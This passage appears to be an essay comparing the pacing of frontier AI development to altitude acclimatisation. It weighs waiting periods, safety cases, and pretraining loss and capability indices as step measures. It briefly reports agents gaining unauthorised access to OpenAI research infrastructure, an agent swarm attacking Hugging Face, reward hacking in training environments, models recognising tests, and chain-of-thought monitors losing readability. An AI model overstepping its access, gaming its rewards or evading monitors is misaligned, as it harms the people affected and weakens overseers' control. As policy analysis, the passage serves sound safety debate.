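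The condition about how companies spend the time is essential, because research does not happen by itself, and in Gan's model a slowdown without research can add to the danger. But research does need time, and Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that it would need time even if AI models did most of the alignment work. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

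It is much less clear how much time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI models speeding up the research. Beidleman's formula rests on records of who fell ill after which schedule. Neither Lifland nor Amodei has anything like it, and nobody has such records for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

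Security, the second candidate, also takes work to improve. Without security, thieves could copy a company's models or its methods for making them. Lifland's colleague Westover (2026) writes in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that foreign states could already steal such methods from AI companies. A company that waits without improving its defences gives thieves longer to break in. Westover does mention one argument for advancing a little further before pausing, which is that more capable models might help to secure the company's systems.

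Users come closest to adapting with time alone. People who work with a system every day learn what it gets wrong without anyone organising it. But they can adapt only to systems they use. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months, its staff have that time to get used to it and the public does not. Westover similarly objects that rules that only block dangerous releases give companies less reason to release models, or to test them on tasks where they might behave badly, so people may underestimate what AI can do. Carlsmith worries about "overhangs", in which progress builds up behind a restraint and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it.

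A gradual release is better for users than a long delay followed by a sudden release. But people who have seen a system work a hundred times may stop checking what it does, which leaves them less prepared for a failure than they were at the start.

Of the things that might adapt during the wait, institutions and law are the slowest. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. According to Scientific American, Anthropic warned that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones, "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The company suggested a global mechanism, loosely modelled on the treaties that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles, for slowing or pausing development so that society could catch up.

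Legislatures seem to respond more to events than to the passage of time. Carlsmith expects that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. Amodei changed his mind because progress had sped up since the summer of 2026 and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If that is typical, institutions adapt mainly to trouble, and a wait without incidents may change them little.

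### Two drugs

Doctors can speed up acclimatisation with a drug, or they can prevent much of the illness without it. The difference is useful for thinking about AI safety measures.

Acetazolamide speeds up acclimatisation. It makes the kidneys pass more bicarbonate, which lets breathing increase sooner, so an adjustment that normally takes three to five days takes one. Besides roughly halving the risk of AMS, it cut the risk of HACE by about two-thirds in the trials that *Altitude hypoxia and hypoxemia* summarises.

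Dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces inflammation, does nothing for acclimatisation, but it works well at preventing altitude illness rather than only hiding it. *Dexamethasone for prevention of AMS, HACE, and HAPE* (Burtscher, Gatterer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 13 trials. In one, 47 people climbed to 4,392 metres, and AMS affected 25% of those on dexamethasone, 53% of those on acetazolamide and 77% of those on a placebo. Another trial recruited people with a history of HAPE. Seven of the nine on a placebo developed it again, and none of the ten on dexamethasone did.

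Symptoms can return when people stop taking dexamethasone. In a third trial, soldiers flew by helicopter to 4,400 metres and fell ill doing heavy work there. Dexamethasone relieved their symptoms, but the symptoms increased again when the treatment ended. The drug can also cause euphoria, which might make a climber feel better than he is. Burtscher and colleagues recommend it for emergencies such as rescue missions and advise against it for trekking and climbing. Armstrong (2020) adds in *Acute Altitude Illness*, a summary of the Wilderness Medical Society's guidelines, that nobody should climb higher after receiving dexamethasone as a treatment.

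A rough way to classify an AI safety measure is to ask what would happen if someone removed it. If a company adds a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, the model can still plan an attack, and anyone who steals it can run it without the filter. The filter resembles dexamethasone, which relieves altitude sickness without helping the climber acclimatise. If the company uses the model to find and repair weaknesses in widely used software, the software stays repaired whatever happens to the model, which is closer to acclimatisation.

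Some measures could either address the causes of misbehaviour or only suppress it. A company that monitors its agents can use the records just to block bad actions, or it can also study them to learn why the agents misbehave. Training can likewise remove the cause of some misbehaviour, or it can teach a model to behave well only in the situations that the company tests. The second result is worse than doing nothing, because the model still misbehaves in other situations and the tests no longer reveal it.

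AI models that do alignment research are the most obvious counterpart to acetazolamide. Carlsmith considers this use of AI very important because human researchers are scarce and slow. But trials in more than 2,000 people support the use of acetazolamide, whereas Lifland calls the companies' plans for automated safety research "nebulous".

Dexamethasone saves lives at altitude, and a company with a dangerous model in use likewise needs protection that works immediately, such as filters. But it would be a mistake to treat that protection as a reason to take the next step.

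### A date or a proof

A wait can end on a fixed date or when the company shows that going on is safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for both kinds of rule. One is a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The other is a government power to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

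The usual way to show that a system is safe enough is a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that applies to a particular use. Westover describes a rule based on safety cases, under which a company would have to argue convincingly before deploying a model that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were unconvinced, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

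A strong argument for requiring a safety case is that a company could otherwise sit out a 90-day wait without doing any safety work. If it needs a safety case, its quickest route to release is to find and fix the model's faults. The requirement also allows a harmless model to be released sooner than 90 days and blocks a dangerous one even after 90 days.

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Governments could start with a halt and work out the approvals later, but he warns that if they cannot sustain an effective global halt for long, they may need a way of approving steps quite soon. The altitude rule also makes further ascent conditional on safety, since a climber who still has symptoms after a rest day should not go higher.

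Westover's objections, published on 30 November 2026, fall into two main kinds. The first would apply even if auditors had a magic box that could tell whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Thieves could still steal a dangerous model that the company never released. Other companies and countries would have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, and there might be too little time to coordinate when the moment came. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. The brakes may work less well than expected, even if the driver knows where the edge is.

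His second objection is that no such box exists, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies would carry on as before with a stamp of approval. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, also call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Westover's two smaller worries are that regulators might favour some companies and that a pause might last long enough for an adversary to build powerful AI first.

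A broader safety case would partly answer the first objection. Amodei's November proposals include risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, covering security and monitoring as well as alignment. These assessments would catch some dangers long before release, but they would not make a promise to slow down later more believable.

The second objection is harder to answer. Lifland, who largely agrees with Westover, accepts that disputed judgements are unavoidable given the current science. He still wants governments to have the power to block models, because otherwise companies would judge the risks of their own products. A flawed safety case can be useful under that arrangement if auditors treat a convincing case as weak evidence of safety and an unconvincing one as a good reason to stop.

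For now, Westover prefers a rule that an inspector could check against a calendar. Companies could not use any model less than six months old for AI research and development, or they would face limits on the computing power they spend on it. He presents this as a stopgap while researchers develop a science of risk assessment, and wants such assessments to inform the pace in the long run. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what to do before anyone can write a credible safety case.

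On that narrower question, Westover seems right that a date is more practical. But the altitude argument doesn't support any particular date. The length of a climber's rest day is based on roughly how fast the body adjusts, which doctors know. Nobody has derived 60 days, or six months, from how long a piece of safety work takes. The delay may also be shorter than it sounds. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. That is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for, because companies would continue their research with the previous model.

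A minimum wait followed by a condition would be closer to what climbers do than either rule alone. The minimum would guarantee some time for the work, and the condition would give companies a reason to do it.

### If no speed is safe

A slower ascent helps only if the climber can survive at the destination. Some critics think superintelligence is like an altitude where climbers can't survive, at least with anything like present knowledge, and that reaching it more slowly would not make it safe.

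In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström repeats an analogy from his response to Amodei's first essay. A car is travelling at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see their own outstretched hand. Amodei proposes slowing to about 50, and Häggström replies that the driver needs to stop. After reading the second essay, which commits Anthropic to a wait of only 14 days, Häggström decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

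Drivers in ordinary fog sensibly slow down, because the safe speed is one at which they can stop within the distance they can see. In Häggström's fog that distance is less than a metre, so the safe speed is practically zero. His conclusion follows from how little the driver can see, and he and Amodei disagree about whether AI companies can see as little. A slower pace leaves more time to act if tests and monitoring give some warning of danger, but otherwise it only delays the harm.

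Westover's cliff image looks similar but supports a different conclusion. His driver may know exactly where the edge is, but the brakes are unreliable, so the driver should start slowing early. Someone can accept that argument and still think approaching the edge slowly enough is worthwhile.

Amodei accepts that a ceiling would be a reason to stop, but doubts that AI has one. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe this, because his company's strategy makes sense only if competent management and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the point without arguing for it, but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. That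 success is weak evidence about much more capable systems, just as feeling well at 4,000 metres is weak evidence that a climber could live at 6,000.

Human physiology sets the ceiling on a mountain, and research during a rest day won't raise it, but an AI ceiling could be temporary. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, and wants an international agreement to hold back dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. On this view, the ceiling results from gaps in researchers' knowledge and may rise as they learn more. Slowing down could then help a great deal, but only if it lasted long enough for the research to succeed, which Lifland thinks means many years. Häggström's recommendation is more drastic, since the options he lists include abandoning the project altogether.

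Amodei calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. Häggström answers that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent it, whatever its competitors do. Lifland would pause first and negotiate with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

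Carlsmith's position is easier to accept for anyone who is unsure where the ceiling is. He argues for "building the brakes" now, so that governments and companies can stop if stronger evidence of danger appears. A climber can turn round at any point on the way up, but an AI company with rivals close behind may be able to stop only if it has arranged this with them in advance.

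## How to measure a step in capability, autonomy or exposure

Metres are a good unit for the climbers' rule because each 500-metre gain lowers oxygen pressure by roughly 6%, whoever is climbing, and because climbers can read the size of the next step from a map in advance.

AI companies have many measures to choose from, but so far nobody has found one with all of these properties. This is partly because capability, autonomy and exposure need separate units, and a limit on one doesn't stop the other two from rising.

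### Users, permissions and agents

Exposure is the easiest of the three to measure. A company can offer a new model to 1% of its users, then to 10%, then to everyone, and it knows the size of each stage in advance. Harm often grows in proportion to exposure. Suppose a fault will hurt one user in 100,000 on a service with 100 million users. A full release would hurt about 1,000 people. A release to 1% would hurt about ten, and their complaints might lead the company to the fault before it expanded the release.

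The proportion of users with access is a poor measure of exposure to harms that a single user can cause. If one person in a million would use the model to plan a serious attack, the first 1% of 100 million users has about a 63% chance of including at least one. An agent that breaks out of the company's test environment can also do damage before the model has any customers.

A gradual rollout caps only exposure. The first 1% of users get the full increase in capability on the first day, along with any permissions the model has. The company's own staff have usually had both for some time. The schedule would be the same whether the model was slightly or far better than its predecessor. This is like flying trekkers to 4,000 metres a few at a time, which reduces how many are ill at once but still takes each of them through the full ascent in an afternoon. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in four sizes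 did limit the capability that reached the public at each stage, although the company had trained the largest version before it released the smallest.

Autonomy has no single unit. An agent gains autonomy when it gets more permissions, when it works longer without a check, or when more copies of it work together. A company can count permissions, but access to a calendar then counts as much as access to the payroll. Frameworks such as HAIF sort autonomy into tiers, but the order of the tiers doesn't show whether the move from the first to the second is larger than the move from the third to the fourth.

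Task length in hours looks more promising. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google about work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research. This is a problem for anyone setting a cap, because a limit of eight hours on the benchmark scale would be about 15 minutes on OpenAI's.

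A company can instead cap how long an agent may work before a person checks the result. It can enforce that limit exactly, but each upgrade to a faster or more capable model lets the agent do more unchecked work in the same time.

The number of agents matters separately because agents can use each other's results. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on a breach of 19 July 2026, in which agents used their peers' work to gain unauthorised access to the company's research infrastructure. A rule that checked agents' permissions one at a time could miss such a breach.

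### What pretraining loss measures

The sharpest dispute is about capability. Since November 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued in public over whether to measure it by pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" and does the same for every other token in a body of text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. For a text of N tokens:

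Loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first token, and so on. A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and one with a probability of 10% adds 2.30. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, learning to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of text. If so, a model's skill at prediction should be a guide to everything else it can do. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also argues that loss, which measures prediction error, sums up broad ability in one number, does not hit a maximum as easily as ordinary benchmarks, and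 may give early notice of abilities that nobody is testing for. A company can also measure loss before reinforcement learning starts. This is the closest AI equivalent to reading the height of the next camp off a map, although the company has already done the pretraining by then.

### The proposed common limits

When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on 22 November 2026, he also proposed that developers commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. He hopes a first limit would lead to a framework for setting later ones.

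The proposal is more like a rule that nobody may sleep above a certain camp until they have acclimatised than a limit on ascent rate. Below the first limit, a company could go as fast as it liked, in one jump or ten. The proposal's value depends on where the limit is set and who checks that a company is ready to pass it.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones, and he expects current methods of auditing models to get worse at the same time. OpenAI's strongest released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. Loss can be converted into the average probability (geometric mean) that a model gives the correct next token. That probability was about 40% for GPT-4o in 2024, and is 47% for Astra and 48% for the unreleased model. It would be about 50%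 in Pachocki's range.

OpenAI could soon reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, excluding the unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the new rate continued from the unreleased model's level, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the old rate, it would have needed roughly a year and a half to reach 0.70 and more than two years to reach 0.68.

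The steep line covers only nine months, though, and the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. A company could lower its model's loss on that text by training it on more code, without the model improving as much at anything else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

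If the acceleration is real, a cap on the yearly fall in loss could have misfired badly. In 2025, a limit of 0.05 a year, more than twice the trend, would have looked generous. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would have reached it in under four months.

### Where loss and capability come apart

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shares the aim of preventing recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he calls loss an excellent research tool. His first objection to using it as a limit is that it doesn't register reinforcement learning. He compares each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 机器之心 gives the values:

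| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
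| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The companies measure loss on different scales, so only comparisons within one company mean anything.

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, and the loss doesn't reflect that training. GPT-4.5 is a stronger pretrained model without the same training in reasoning. It has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

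Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A company that set its pace by loss alone would have recorded almost no gain in capability over that time, even though its models improved enormously.

Loss has started falling again, but equal drops in loss still don't bring equal gains in capability. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, loss fell by three times as much, but the score rose by only 2 points. Rounding may explain part of the difference. According to 机器之心, METR found the same thing at OpenAI, where loss began falling much faster during 2026 but the capability index didn't speed up comparably.

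*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's summary that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. Loss is therefore useful as an alarm, since a model with a much lower loss than its predecessors is probably at least as capable as they were. But setting a cap requires an upper bound, so loss is a poor measure for that purpose, just as an altimeter that never read too high but sometimes read 2,000 metres too low would be a poor instrument for choosing the next camp.

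This objection applies only partly to Pachocki's wording, since he wants limits based on perplexity and other measurements. But if o1 can gain 15 points with no change in loss, the limits will have to rely heavily on those other measurements.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards a more dangerous way of building models, in which they put a smaller pretrained model through much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and a flaw in one of them can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. As evidence that stronger pretraining is safer, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four Claude models that entered the later stages of training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which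 has the weakest pretraining, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest.

Four models from one company are thin evidence, as Kaplan concedes, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising a test, which may have raised its score. There is also contrary evidence from OpenAI, which has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, leaving less for a monitor to read. Kaplan answers that the monitoring models can get stronger at the same rate. That may prove true, but OpenAI has already reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning has become somewhat less readable.

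### Gaming and tokenisers

A developer near a loss limit could raise its model's loss to comply, whereas climbers can't change the height of a mountain. Kaplan lists several ways to raise the loss without weakening the finished model. The developer could alter how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) declines near the end of training, add a second training objective, or switch to a method that doesn't aim directly at predicting the next token. It could also leave small format mismatches between the test text and the training data.

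This can happen without deliberate cheating. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by letting the loss rise. To get a lower score on a capability index, it would have to make a worse product or misreport its results, and auditors are more likely to catch that.

Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar complaint in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replies that loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages it on a particular dataset. Capability scores leave some room for choice in which configuration to test. For example, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the public one. A company under a cap would have reason to report whichever configuration scored lower.

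Loss can also mislead when everyone is honest. It is an average per token, and each company uses different software, called a tokeniser, to cut text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 100 for both. If one tokeniser cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the losses are 1.00 and 0.77. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. In the published figures, Claude 1, from 2023, has a loss of 0.313, less than half that of GPT-6.2 Astra, so a direct comparison would be misleading.

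Different test texts must account for some of that gap. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the effect of the tokeniser, and several OpenAI employees replied to the criticism that an adjustment would not be hard. A common test text would be harder to arrange, because it would have to stay out of every company's training data. OpenAI's own series may not be consistent either, since Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

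### What else to measure

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track a model's overall capability at the end of training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of that research still involves people. Outside evaluators based inside the companies, with access like that of employees, would test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this.

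Such access matters because companies now take large steps in private, where a cap on public releases would not apply. In August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, practically the same as that of Fable 5.2, which it released in November. Its internal model from November scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the company's index.

Using several measures also requires a rule for combining them. The cautious rule is that a company stops at whichever limit it reaches first, but then one badly chosen limit determines how fast the whole deployment can proceed.

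California's and New York's frontier AI laws use a simpler unit, the number of computing operations in training, and apply above 10²⁶. Operations are easy to count, but Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Algorithms have improved so fast that the same number of operations now produces a much more capable model. Anthropic tried to allow for this in its 2023 safety policy with a measure called effective compute.

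### A cap of 3.5 points a quarter

The public *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, puts models on a single scale by combining many benchmarks. A page of notes on the group, titled *Epoch AI*, identifies the method as item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In the standard form of such a model:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−k(C − D))

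C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A statistician estimates all three from the results of many models on many benchmarks.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, or 3.5 points a quarter. Suppose a regulator capped increases at that rate. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which raised the record from 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to 174. That 5-point step exceeds a quarter's allowance by 1.5 points, which would take a little under six weeks to build up. If a full quarter's allowance had been available on 9 November, the cap would have delayed the release until about the middle of December.

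The delay is short because a cap set at the average pace spreads out the larger steps without lowering the average. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score nearly doubled in April 2024, so a cap based on the average before then would be about half as large. The index is not evidence that either pace is safe, since the 3.5 points describe only what companies have been doing. The climbers' 500 metres is at least based on evidence about illness, although that evidence is weak.

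The index is also too imprecise for such a small cap. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about twice as wide as the quarterly allowance. A model's score can also change. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had Fable 5.1 at 166 in October, and by November Astra's score was 169. New benchmark results most likely shifted the estimates. A developer could use up most of a quarter's allowance that way without changing its model.

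A single score hides differences between skills. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. A cap meant to limit the danger of cyberattacks should probably follow the software score, which ranks Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra, the reverse of their order on the single score. A high score also doesn't guarantee competence at a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the group's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

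The choice of index matters as much as the size of the cap. Anthropic's version adds many private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the notes in *Epoch AI*. dprkay cites a trend of about 29 points a year on Anthropic's version, or just over 7 points a quarter. Epoch AI's figure is 14 points a year, and part of the difference may be that Anthropic has improved faster than the industry's best score. The 6.9 points between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's November internal model would fit within an average quarter on Anthropic's index, but would be nearly twice the limit if a regulator applied the public index's cap of 3.5 points.

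### Whose last level counts?

Climbers measure each step from their own altitude, because one climber's ascent does not acclimatise another. In AI, the leading companies overtake each other, and the size of the step in the November figures depends on where it starts.

According to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 shared the top score with GPT-6 Astra in October. Fable 5.2 was therefore a step of about 5 points over both Anthropic's own best model and the industry record. About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled Fable 5.2, a step of about 5 points for OpenAI. Both companies broke the cap if we measure each step from the company's own previous level, but if we measure from the industry record, Anthropic broke it and OpenAI took no step.

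Counting from the record also lets a company that has fallen behind make a large jump. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 166 in October. With the record at 174, Google could have gone to 177.5 in a single step of 11.5 points. If the rule counted from each company's own level, Google could have gone only to 169.5. It would have little reason to accept that rule, because it would never catch up if its rivals used their full allowance every quarter.

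If companies take turns in the lead, the record can rise faster than intended even though each company obeys the cap. Suppose each may release one model a quarter, scoring up to 3.5 points above the current record. If the record is 169, Anthropic could release a model at 172.5, and OpenAI could release one at 176 a few weeks later. If both did this every quarter, the record would rise by 28 points in a year, twice the intended amount. With three companies it would rise by 42. A shared allowance of 3.5 points a quarter for all companies together would prevent this, but the first company to release would use it up, so companies would have a reason to rush.

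The right starting point for measuring a step depends on what has to adapt. Users, courts and legislatures adapt to the best AI available to the public, so for them a step is best measured from the current record. A company's security and monitoring have to cope with its own models, and a company that jumps 11.5 points has had no practice with models in between. A scheme would probably need both a shared limit on how far the record can rise in one step and a limit on each company's own steps.

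### Do small inputs give small changes?

A cap on loss, computing power or research time limits the danger only if small changes in them produce small changes in what a model can do. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AI safety calls a version of this premise approximate continuity. Under this premise, general capability won't jump far in response to modest increases in inputs such as computing power and research effort. Capability could still rise quickly over time. If AI models do more of the research, the inputs could multiply within months, and capability could rise just as fast.

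The index's record mostly supports the premise. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the apparent accelerations were the same change at two companies. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's scores followed a roughly straight line before and after the change, with no sudden jump between the two. Kaplan's remark that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining also fits the premise.

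GPT-4o and o1 are evidence against assuming continuity, where a small increase in input produces a small increase in capability, at least for any one input. The score rose by 15.5 points with almost no change in pretraining. The gain might look proportionate if we counted everything OpenAI put into o1, including the reinforcement learning and the research behind it. Continuity is more plausible for all the inputs together than for any one of them, but most proposed caps apply to only one.

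Individual abilities can also change much faster than the average. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. At the average pace, the index rises by about 7 points in that time. Such a change doesn't require a jump in C, because in the index's formula the chance of success changes fastest when a model's capability is close to the difficulty of the task. An equally fast move from rare to routine success would matter far more if the task were breaking into bank networks than it does for a video game.

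Nobody can yet predict where on the scale such changes will happen. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss in OpenAI's models.

Even a perfectly smooth relationship would not guarantee small steps after a halt. Stein-Perlman objects that limits on the models a company trains still let it keep improving its methods. When the halt ends, or if China steals the methods and ignores the halt, all those improvements can go into the next model at once. He would rather cap computing power or, failing that, make companies wait before using new models.

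## Waiting periods and capped steps at AI companies

AI companies have held models back since at least 2019, but they have hardly ever promised to limit how far the next model may go beyond the last. Nearly every measure they have tried delays a release, a training run or, since November 2026, the use of a new model in research. The effect depends heavily on which of these a company delays. By one estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

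### From GPT-2 to Anthropic's testing intervals

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. Each was two to three times the size of the one before, and OpenAI decided on each release as it went along. With the last release, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay was less useful, because two researchers from Brown University had published their own version of the largest model in August.

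Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because the technology was new and the company wasn't sure how safe the model was.

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy with a threshold that resembles a step cap. The company promised to re-test a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective compute rose fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that halves the computation needed counts as doubling effective compute.

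The fourfold figure determined how often Anthropic tested a model as its effective compute grew, but did not limit how fast it could grow. A model whose effective compute grew 64-fold would be tested three times (4 × 4 × 4 = 64), and those tests could all fall within a year or a month. A climber under the same rule would see a doctor every 500 metres but could climb any distance in a day. Anthropic promised to pause if a test showed dangerous abilities before the matching protections were ready. A revision in October 2024 kept the fourfold figure and lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

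In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Under the revised policy, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a lead over its competitors. A climber following a similar rule would stop ascending when a headache began only if nobody was close behind.

### The measures of 2026

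In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from a way to slow or temporarily halt AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone.

Around the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Headlines collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief reported more than 1,100 signatures and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The letter did not commit anyone to a particular speed.

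In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei became the first head of a frontier company to give numbers. He proposed a legal waiting period and described three things Anthropic was already doing or about to do.

| Measure | What it limits | How long it lasts | Who can extend it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed US law | Use of a significantly more capable model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | A government agency | Outside evaluators based in the company, under the same proposals |
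| Anthropic's waiting period | The same use, for each of its models that advances the frontier | 14 days | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside evaluators on site |
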